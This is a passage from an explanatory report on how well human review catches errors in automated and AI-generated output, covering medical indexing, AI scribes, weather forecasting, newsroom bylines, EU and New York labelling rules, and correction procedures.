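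MTIA hid human studies of all kinds about twice as often as people did, and clinical trials about seven times as often. The clinical trials matter more to people who review treatments, but with only five cases, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 17. The follow-up's overall result for MTIX is encouraging, but it gives no separate figure for clinical trials, so it can't show how much MTIX has reduced the sevenfold difference.

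### Apple trees and the one-third figure

The original sources do not support two other widely cited findings that seem to show MTIX still needs a lot of human help. Giustini and colleagues conclude that about a third of records still need human curation to correct errors and add missed concepts. They also blame MTIX for putting the heading for apple trees, *Malus*, on 135 of 1,705 records that used "apple" in some other sense.

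The one-third figure, from the NLM Technical Bulletin, is the share of automatically indexed articles that NLM planned to have people curate. NLM chose these articles for their importance to users, such as those that report clinical trials or involve genes. The figure reflects a decision about how much to check, like the risk tiers a news service might set. It isn't MTIX's error rate, which could be higher or lower.

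Wilson searched for the apple study's records in June 2024, two months after NLM introduced MTIX, so the program had indexed only 82 of the 1,705. All 82 were correct, and earlier algorithms made all 135 errors. They had treated "bad apples", Apple Inc. and, in one case, a mention of Isaac Newton as references to fruit. By the rule of three, 82 records without an error put MTIX's error rate for this heading below about 4 percent, compared with 8.3 percent for its predecessors.

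Wilson looked only at records that had the heading, so the study can't show how many articles about apples lack it. Such omissions can be severe. Askin and colleagues cite research that found no MTIA record with the heading "Intersex Persons", although about 100 should have had it. Wilson describes a cancer editorial called "Tackling Metastasis" that had the headings "Football" and "Athletic Performance" but none for cancer, so someone searching by cancer headings would not have found it.

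In *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts*, Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues (2025) judged a sample of MTIA's records from early 2023 and found that the headings represented the main concepts in only 53 percent. The 47 percent failure rate is much worse than 4.2 percent, but it covers every important heading on a record instead of one. The paper also gives no rate for human indexers, who might have failed fairly often too. Researchers would need to repeat the test with MTIX and with people to tell whether automation has made the index as a whole less accurate.

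### The dictation study of 2018

Medical dictation offers a better test of review, because researchers can follow the same text from one stage to the next. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that 144 doctors dictated in 2016 at two US health organisations. Software transcribed each recording, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own transcript of every recording and compared all three versions with it.

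| Version | Errors per 100 words | Errors in total | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 7.4 | 8,161 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 461 | 14.7% |
| After the doctor signed | 0.3 | 328 | 7.8% |

Transcriptionists cut the total number of errors by 94 percent, and doctors then cut the remainder by 29 percent. The doctors did better on the errors that mattered, which they reduced from 41 to 21. The transcriptionists worked first and took out the easy mistakes, so the comparison doesn't show that they are better reviewers than doctors. But they also had the recording, and correcting the text was their job. Half of the notes waited more than 23 hours for the doctor's signature, and by then the doctor's memory of the dictation had probably faded.

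Transcriptionists put question marks around a blank where they couldn't make out a word, and the doctor was supposed to fill it in. Sixteen signed notes still had these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. The marks are easy to see, so some doctors almost certainly didn't read what they signed. A signature alone is therefore weak evidence of review.

Comparisons of error rates also depend on the unit used. The signed notes had 0.3 errors per 100 words, but the average note had about 500 words, and 42 percent of the signed notes contained at least one error. Later reviews have mixed up such measures. Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, set the 7.4 percent beside a "word error rate" of 71 percent in emergency departments. The 71 percent is the share of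 emergency notes with at least one error, as is clear from their introduction. The matching figure in the dictation study is 96 percent, so the emergency notes did better on that measure.

Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study of their own that found 0.45 errors per 100 words in typed notes, but they did not compare dictated notes with typed ones. If both studies counted errors the same way, dictation with two rounds of review was about as accurate as typing, and unreviewed dictation had about 16 times the error rate of typing.

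### Notes that AI writes from a conversation

The software of 2016 only transcribed what the doctor said. Newer tools, often called AI scribes, record and transcribe the conversation between doctor and patient, then have a language model write the note. The transcripts have improved. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on dictated orthodontic records in which the best commercial system got 5.4 percent of words wrong and an experimental one 3.7 percent. Professional transcribers in general get about 6 percent wrong. One system in the test still changed an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes.

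The language model can then add further mistakes. O'Kane and colleagues report that 1.47 percent of the sentences in AI-written notes contained fabrications, and that the notes omitted 3.45 percent of the sentences in transcripts. Clinicians classed 44 percent of the fabrications and 16.7 percent of the omissions as major, meaning they could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

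The two rates have different bases, and a conversation is much longer than the note about it. Suppose a 100-sentence consultation produces a 25-sentence note. At the reported rates, the note will contain 0.16 major fabrications and omit 0.58 major facts on average. A single fabrication is more likely to be dangerous than a single omission, but a patient is over three times as likely to be affected by a major omission as by a major fabrication.

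Clinicians also leave things out of their notes. O'Kane and colleagues cite a finding that nurses' records lacked about half of the patient problems that came up in conversation. In studies that compared AI notes directly with clinicians' own, the AI notes omitted less but contained more irrelevant or invented detail. Switching to AI may therefore reduce one kind of error while increasing another, so the total number of errors might not show whether patients are safer.

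There is much less evidence on how well doctors correct notes drafted by AI scribes. To show that human review helps, O'Kane and colleagues cite the 2018 dictation study, in which the share of notes with a significant error fell from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. But most of that fall came from corrections by a transcriptionist who had the recording, and most AI scribes leave the draft to the doctor alone. The doctors' review roughly halved the share that remained. If doctors did equally well without a transcriptionist, far more than 7.8 percent of notes would still have a significant error. They might catch more errors, because the easy ones would still be there, or fewer, because invented text reads more smoothly than garbled speech.

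In the Seoul study of discharge notes, five of six doctors removed the one fabrication, while in the Baltimore experiment doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, which suggests how widely results can vary. A hospital could narrow the range by repeating the 2018 method with its own scribe, comparing the recording, the draft and the signed note. It would have to keep some recordings, which are the only complete source a reviewer could check, but many products delete them to protect privacy.

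Review also takes time. In one simulation, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. In a trial of two commercial scribes against ordinary practice, only one reduced the time doctors spent on notes, and only modestly. Many studies without a comparison group report larger savings, but the doctors who choose to use a scribe may be the ones it suits.

### Forecasters and automated guidance

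Weather services can find forecast errors without hiring auditors, because the actual weather is known within days. A forecaster usually starts with automated guidance, edits it and publishes the result. Comparing both versions with the observed weather shows how the editing changed the forecast's accuracy.

For decades, much of this guidance in the United States has come from model output statistics (MOS), which correct a physics-based model's known biases at each weather station. *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Compared to Operational, Consensus, and Weighted Model Output Statistics* (Baars and Mass, 2005) compared MOS with official forecasts of temperature and rain at 29 US stations. A simple average of several MOS forecasts matched or beat the forecasters at nearly every station. The forecasters did best relative to MOS on the first day and when temperatures were far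 from the seasonal normal.

*Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak et al., 2014) examined forecasters at a national US centre over many years, and the result depended on what the researchers compared them with.

| Forecast | Automated comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An inch or more of rain, one day ahead | Two US physics-based models | Forecasters 20 to 40 percent better |
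| An inch or more of rain, one day ahead | The main European model | Forecasters 5 to 15 percent better |
| Maximum temperature, several days ahead | MOS from one US model | Forecasters better |
| Rain and maximum temperature | The best corrected ensemble | Forecasters no better |

An ensemble is a set of model runs from slightly different starting conditions. The best ensemble in the study also corrected for bias and local terrain, and was available at about the same time as the forecasters' version. A weather service that compared its forecasters only with a raw model would conclude that they added a lot, even though better software would have given users the same accuracy.

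Forecasters' large changes were generally more useful than that average suggests. When they changed a MOS temperature by 8 degrees Fahrenheit or more, they usually made it much more accurate. They presumably made such changes only when they had a strong reason, such as a cold front the model had misplaced. For routine temperatures, it may be sensible to leave the guidance alone unless there is specific evidence against it, and to spend the time saved on storms and heavy rain.

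These studies predate AI weather models, which learn from past weather instead of solving equations for the atmosphere. In *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023), Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind found their model GraphCast more accurate than the leading European physics-based model on 90 percent of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. A later DeepMind model, GenCast, produces an ensemble of forecasts. In *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (2024), Price and colleagues found it better than the European ensemble on 97 percent of 1,320 measures. The European forecasting centre began running its own AI model alongside its physics-based one in February 2025.

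Both of DeepMind's tests compared programs with each other, so they don't show whether forecasters can still improve on the best guidance. They do suggest that improving on it has become harder. An edit that would have corrected a common error in the old model may now make an accurate forecast worse. A weather service can test this from its archive by scoring the AI guidance and the edited forecast separately for each variable and lead time. It should also score unusual days separately, because people need forecasts most on those days and an AI model may do worse on weather that is rare in its training data.

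### When supervision lowers accuracy

A reviewer can spoil correct items as well as fix faulty ones. If p is the raw error rate, d is the share of errors the reviewer fixes and h is the share of correct items the reviewer makes wrong, then:

residual error rate = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)h

Review lowers accuracy when (1 − p)h is greater than p·d, where p is the share of items that are faulty, d is the share of faulty items the reviewer fixes, and h is the share of correct items the reviewer spoils. Suppose 4 percent of 1,000 items are faulty and a reviewer fixes 60 percent of them, or 24. Review then yields no net gain if the reviewer also spoils 24 of the 960 correct items, or 2.5 percent. If the software improves until only 1 percent of items are faulty, the same reviewer fixes six, and spoiling just six of the 990 correct items, or 0.6 percent, cancels the gain. A reviewer who continues to fix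 and spoil items at the same rates can therefore begin to lower accuracy when the software improves.

The largest summary of experiments on this question is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone.

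People and AI together were more accurate than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but less accurate than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment, which tested identifying birds in pictures, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the combination 90 percent. In another, which tested spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the combination 69 percent.

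A likely explanation is that people who know a subject well can tell when to trust the AI. The bird experts could recognise many of the AI's mistakes. The people judging hotel reviews were only slightly more accurate than chance, so when they overruled the AI they were often wrong. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference across the experiments.

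The finding is not a reason for a newsroom to stop checking an accurate model. Most of the experiments asked people to choose an answer, and in many of them people had no document to check the answer against, whereas an editor can check a summary against its source. The finding applies more directly to an editor who changes a figure because it feels wrong.

Only about a tenth of the results concerned creating something, such as a text or an image. In those, people and software together did slightly better than the better of the two alone, though the gain was not statistically significant. The average result was significantly better for creative tasks than for decisions. People and software may combine well on a text because each can do a different part of it, but there were too few experiments to be sure.

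*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, 2024) came too late for the meta-analysis but fits its main result. In this experiment, fifty doctors worked through written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored a median of 76 percent, and those with only their usual resources scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 by itself scored about 16 points higher than the doctors with their usual resources. This shows that people with access to a better answer may not use it. It doesn't show that GPT-4 could replace a doctor, because the researchers had carefully written its instructions, and someone had already examined the patients and selected the facts for each case.

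Dividing the work between a person and a machine can produce better results than having them judge everything together. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström et al., 2025) reports on about 106,000 women in Sweden who were randomly assigned to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each X-ray, or to screening with AI. The software sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, with 44 percent fewer readings and almost the same rate of false alarms. Because the trial tested the whole arrangement, it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from sending high-risk images to a second reader and how much came from the marks.

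## Publishing, correcting and answering for errors

Even a good check lets errors through. In the worked example, people read all 1,000 items the service publishes each day, and 16 are still wrong. Somebody has to answer for those items, and staff need a way to find and correct them. Both tasks are much easier if the service saves the right information when it publishes each item.

### What to save and what to tell readers

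Software can save most of the record automatically: the source as it stood when the model read it, the version of the model and its instructions, the draft, the published text, the reviewer's name and the time of approval. The reviewer then notes which details they checked and what they checked them against. If that note takes 15 seconds per item, a service that reviews 1,000 items a day will spend about four hours daily on these notes, so it may want to ask for them only in the higher risk tiers.

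Comparing the draft with the published text shows what a reviewer changed but not what they checked, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong leaves the text unchanged. The length of a review is useful evidence mainly when it is too short for a real check. Nobody can check a 600-word article in four seconds, but a five-minute review may or may not have included a phone call.

Readers need less than this. They learn much more from "A model wrote this summary, and the reporter checked it against her story" than from "produced with AI assistance". They also need an address for reporting mistakes. Few of the flagged articles in the newspaper audit disclosed any use of AI.

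The byline on an item should name someone who could have stopped its publication. Tobitt reports that Cleveland.com removed the byline of the reporter who had been on her honeymoon and credited the story to an "Express Desk", whose biography says that staff review and edit what its AI tools help to produce. The new byline no longer credits someone who was absent, but it doesn't name the person who approved the story. An editor tracing an error needs that name, so the internal record should contain it.

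A person can take responsibility for text that a machine wrote. In August 2026 the investor Stanley Druckenmiller confirmed that he had used AI to write an opinion article for The Wall Street Journal, and said he had rejected some of its suggestions. "My name is on the piece," he told the news site NOTUS. "It's my message." The Journal arguably should have told readers about the use of AI, but Druckenmiller had decided what the article would argue and was willing to defend it.

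### McClatchy's bylines

Reporters at McClatchy, which owns newspapers in nearly 30 US markets, often have much less control over AI text that carries their names. The company's "content scaling agent", built on Anthropic's model Claude, turns a published story into new versions of 200 to 1,500 words for chosen audiences, or into bullet points or a video script. In April 2026, for example, the Miami Herald published a 212-word version of a reporter's 1,100-word story about supermarket scales. TheWrap's *More Stories, More Inventory* reports that the credit line depends on the paper's union contract:

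| Newspaper | Credit on the AI version |
|---|---|
| Centre Daily Times (no union at the time) | "Reporting by" the original reporter, "produced with AI assistance" |
| Miami Herald | "Produced using AI based on original work by" the reporter |
| Sacramento Bee | "Edited by" a top editor, "produced with AI assistance" |

Kathy Vetter, McClatchy's chief of staff for local news, told staff in March that the company would put reporters' names on the new versions unless their contracts let them refuse, in which case it would publish the versions without crediting them. Another executive said that the names show "authority" to Google, whose search results bring readers to the sites. That may be a sound commercial reason for a byline, but it doesn't show whether the reporter checked the text.

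Vetter also said that reporters at the Wichita Eagle and the Raleigh News & Observer substantially rework the drafts and choose to use their own bylines. If so, those bylines do indicate that the reporters have control over the stories. A reporter who can neither stop a story nor remove their name from it is in a much worse position, and readers may still blame them for its mistakes, as Straight Arrow's *These newspapers are using reporters’ names on AI-written articles* points out.

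McClatchy's policy sensibly requires the reporters who worked on the original story to review the new version, and Bergens Tidende relies on the same kind of check. But in April, a Sacramento Bee article made with the tool confused the experiences of different women who had accused a congressman of sexual assault. The reporters had reviewed it and missed the mistake, according to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026). An editor later had the line removed, but the paper published no correction. A McClatchy executive described the problem as a lack of clarity about which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. One case can't show how often the check fails, but it does show that reporters who know a story can still miss a summary that gives one person's words to another.

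Unions at the Herald, the Bee, the Kansas City Star and the Idaho Statesman filed grievances against McClatchy, as did a guild representing several newsrooms in Washington state. CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026) says the unions accuse the company of introducing the tool without the advance notice their contracts require for major technological changes. The unions could therefore win without a ruling on whether the articles are accurate or who should check them.

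More than 30 members of the Bee's union told management on March 27 that they would withhold their bylines, according to TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*. A union officer at the Statesman told CJR that reporters there fear they will fall behind in the page-view counts that managers track if they refuse. NewsGuild's *Journalists rapidly unionize after Pennsylvania newsroom rolls out AI*, the union's own account, says the Centre Daily Times replaced a generic AI byline with reporters' names in February, and that all seven of its journalists later asked the company to recognise their union.

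Withholding a byline keeps reporters from appearing to vouch for text they don't control. But it leaves open who will check that text, and the editor named instead probably knows less about the story.

### The EU's exception for reviewed text

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires organisations to disclose that AI generated or altered a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They do not have to disclose this if the text has had "human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

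This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The year's amendments to the act, known as the Omnibus, did not postpone it. For AI systems that were already on the market, they moved the deadline for a separate requirement, machine-readable marking of output under Article 50(2), to 2 December. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine for breaking the transparency rules at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

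The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define human review as deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The reviewer must at least check the facts. This definition is close to that of expert assistance. A sports editor who approves summaries of drug trials would not meet it. Editorial control means that an editor has the authority in practice to approve, change or reject the text on its substance.

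A spelling check, an automated review, a cursory approval or an editorial policy isn't enough to qualify a text for the exception to the labelling requirement. The exception no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after an editor has approved the text, so a newsroom that lets software shorten or update approved stories has to review them again or label them.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. The European Commission (2026) approved their content on 20 July but postponed formal adoption until translations were ready.

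The labelling duty, which depends on human review, covers a newspaper's AI summary of a council decision but not a news summary that a chatbot gives to one user, because that summary isn't published. Editors have the least chance to review chatbot answers like this. The act separately requires chatbot makers to let people know that they are dealing with AI.

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains how an organisation can show that it complies. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the code came out on 10 June and has been formally assessed as adequate. Media companies that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories have to identify who holds editorial responsibility and describe the staff and procedures they use for review, but they don't have to document the review of individual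 texts.

Under the guidelines, the test is whether someone examined the substance of a particular text, but the evidence expected under the code is mainly about the organisation. A publisher with a good policy and no record of individual reviews may follow the code and still be unable to prove that anyone checked the article a regulator asks about.

### New York's FAIR News Act

New York's legislature passed a labelling bill for news in June 2026, by 53 votes to 7 in the Senate and 130 to 1 in the Assembly, the Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026) reports. Governor Kathy Hochul has until December 31 to sign or veto the bill, which would take effect 60 days after she signed it, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026).

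The final text of the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) requires only a prominent label on news content that generative AI "substantially" created. The penalty is $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one, and a court can order a publisher to stop breaking the law. The first version the Senate printed, in July 2025, required a worker with the authority to approve, reject or change AI content to review it before publication, but legislators dropped that clause.

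Content that is eligible for copyright registration needs no label. US copyright protects what a person has authored, so this exemption depends on human writing, not on checking. If an editor verifies every fact in a machine's draft but changes nothing, the editor has probably added no authorship, and the story needs a label. Rewriting the draft freely may well earn the exemption, even if the editor checks no facts.

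Hilke Schellmann, who teaches journalism at New York University, finds the word "substantial" too vague to guide a newsroom, since it's unclear whether using AI for grammar or research would count. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press objects on constitutional grounds, because the state would be telling news organisations what to print. In Straight Arrow's *New York wants cigarette-style labels on AI-generated fake news*, a publishers' representative complains that even an accurate story would have to carry a label that makes it look unreliable. The same article mentions an AI-generated story which claimed that the law was in force two days after its sponsor had introduced it, and a site that publishes such a story may not comply with a labelling rule.

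In November Hochul vetoed a different bill that would have required AI platforms to warn users that AI output may be inaccurate. WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) quotes her objection to a "one-size-fits-all approach" that would also have covered artistic work. The veto is a weak guide to her decision on the FAIR News Act, because that bill covers only news media but interferes more directly with what journalists publish.

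### Politico and Air Canada

Newsrooms can change their own AI guidelines whenever they like, but a union contract binds both sides. Politico's contract required the company to give 60 days' notice of new AI tools and to maintain human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract by publishing live AI summaries of political events in 2024 and by offering subscribers an AI tool that wrote policy reports. The New York Times already forbids journalists to use generative AI without human guidance and review, but CJR reports that the company is reluctant to put that rule in its union contract because it wants flexibility as the technology changes.

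An organisation can also be liable to the users it misleads. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told a customer he could apply for a bereavement discount after he had travelled, although another page on its site said he couldn't. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault, since a customer has no way of knowing which parts of a company's website are reliable.

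| Rule | What counts as oversight | Evidence that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Someone with relevant knowledge checks the substance, or an editor controls it, and a named person or body is responsible | A record of who checked this text and against what, and a public contact for the responsible person or body |
| FAIR News Act, as passed | None required. Human authorship can remove the label | Drafts that show what a person wrote |
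| Politico's union contract | People at Politico oversee AI used in newsgathering | Records of editors reviewing the output, and the date of the notice to the union |
| Air Canada decision | Reasonable care that the answers are accurate | Test questions compared with the fare rules, and a log of fixes |

### What labels and oversight do to trust

How readers react to AI labels partly determines whether publishers want to avoid them. In a Gallup survey cited by Straight Arrow, more than a third of respondents said they would trust information less if a news outlet disclosed that AI had helped to write it, while only 7 percent said they would trust it more.

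The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism asked about 12,000 adults in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US how comfortable they were with different kinds of news. LaPierre (2025), in *AI and news*, gives the results:

| How people and AI share the work | Comfortable |
|---|---|
| Entirely people | 62% |
| Mostly people, with help from AI | 43% |
| Mostly AI, with some human oversight | 21% |
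| Entirely AI | 12% |

Readers seem to care more about who produced the news than about whether someone checked it afterwards. LaPierre concludes that trust rises in proportion to human oversight, but three of the four answers also differ in who does most of the work. The last two answers come closest to isolating oversight, which adds nine percentage points to trust. Moving from mostly AI to mostly people adds 22.

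"Some human oversight" is also vague, and people might feel differently about a reporter who had checked every fact. The survey measured what respondents say about news in general, not how they react to a particular article. Respondents also disapproved of using AI to rewrite stories for different audiences, which is the main purpose of McClatchy's tool.

### Do these rules reward a signature?

A publisher can avoid the EU label by having a person review the text properly or just click "approve". In the worked example, reading a day's 1,000 items takes 33 hours, while approving them at three seconds each takes 50 minutes. Readers see an unlabelled article either way. If labels reduce trust, the exception could therefore remove them from the texts that most need them, while a more honest publisher labels its work and loses readers.

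Defenders of the rule can reply that the guidelines exclude cursory approval. Publishers also have a reason to check properly, because whoever holds editorial responsibility has to answer for what goes wrong.

The strength of that reason depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose a share q of published errors leads to a claim or fine, which costs the publisher D dollars on average. A publisher that cares only about its own costs then weighs the cost of checking against q·D per error instead of the full harm L. At the worked example's rates, a $1 check pays only if q·D exceeds about $42. If one error in 100 leads to a claim or fine, the average cost of each has to exceed about $4,200. A serious libel case could easily cost that much, but a bill the size of Air Canada's is far too small. Liability therefore gives publishers much more reason to check accusations carefully than to check opening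 hours.

A publisher may also check carefully to protect its reputation, but only if readers hear about its errors. The best way to encourage careful checking is to make it easier to detect review in name only. An outside auditor could choose 20 published articles at random, ask for the record of each review and repeat the check. A press council or an auditor bound to protect sources would be better suited to this than a ministry, because newsrooms have good reason to keep their working notes from the state.

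New York's original bill would have required both a label and a review. Because reviewed articles would still have carried the label, publishers would have had less to gain from falsely claiming a review. But readers couldn't have told a carefully checked article from a barely read one, which is a good reason for a label to describe the check.

### A correction procedure

When someone reports an error, the service should first correct or withdraw that item if it could do harm. Then staff can work through the rest:

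1. Log the error. Note what the item said, what the source says, who noticed, and how long the item had been public.
2. Use the saved record to find the cause. The source may have been wrong, the model may have changed it, or a person may have introduced the mistake while editing. Find out as well why the check missed it.
3. Search for other items with the same cause, including older ones.
4. Correct every affected item, and add a note that states what was wrong.
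5. Tell everyone who received a copy, and correct any summaries, translations or recordings made from it.

In the council story, the model turned a saving of $180,000 over three years into $180,000 a year. If the site has published 2,000 summaries since it last changed the model, rechecking them all at five minutes each would take 167 hours. A text search might find 140 whose sources give a figure for several years, and staff could check those in about 12 hours. They could then audit 300 of the other 1,860, which would take another 25 hours. If they find no such error, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 1 percent, so up to about 19 errors could remain. The audit may not be worth the time for errors about small savings, but it would be for errors about medicine doses.

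Replacing faulty software does not correct what it has already published, so the existing errors still have to be found. When Wilson searched MEDLINE for articles wrongly indexed under apple trees, the headings were still there, although NLM had replaced the programs that assigned them.

In January 2023, the technology news site CNET audited all 77 articles it had published using an AI tool, after the news site Futurism pointed out mistakes. Most of the articles were about personal finance, and CNET had told readers that its editors had reviewed and fact-checked them. One said that $10,000 saved at 3 percent would earn $10,300 in the first year, when the right answer is $300. CNET corrected 41 of the articles and said that only a few needed substantial correction. Others had faults such as swapped digits, incomplete company names or phrases that weren't original.

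CNET was right to check for more than errors in interest calculations, because a search for those alone would have missed the copied phrases. The audit also showed how unreliable CNET's promised human review had been, which nobody could have learned from one article.

A useful correction explains both the AI tool's error and the check that was missed. In a confirmed case from 2026, The New York Times published a quotation from the Canadian opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, that was actually an AI tool's summary of his views. In a note quoted in CJR, the newspaper explained that the tool had presented the summary as a quotation and that the reporter should have checked it. To find similar errors, an editor would need to know which quotations in earlier stories came from the same tool, and few newsrooms will know that unless reporters have logged it.

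The Sacramento Bee deleted the sentence about the women without telling readers, so anyone who had already read it had no way to learn that it was wrong. Tools like McClatchy's also make corrections more work, because one faulty story can have several versions for different audiences. The service has to link each version to the original so that editors don't correct one and leave the others online.

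Correction notices have to go out through the same channels as the error. When a false report of a California earthquake was cancelled in 2015, the cancellation never reached USGS's email subscribers. A news agency should send corrections through the feed that carried the story and ask customers to confirm that they have changed their copies. A chatbot has no such feed, but its operator may have logs. After a complaint like the one against Air Canada, an airline could search the logs for other questions about bereavement fares and write to every customer who got the same wrong answer.
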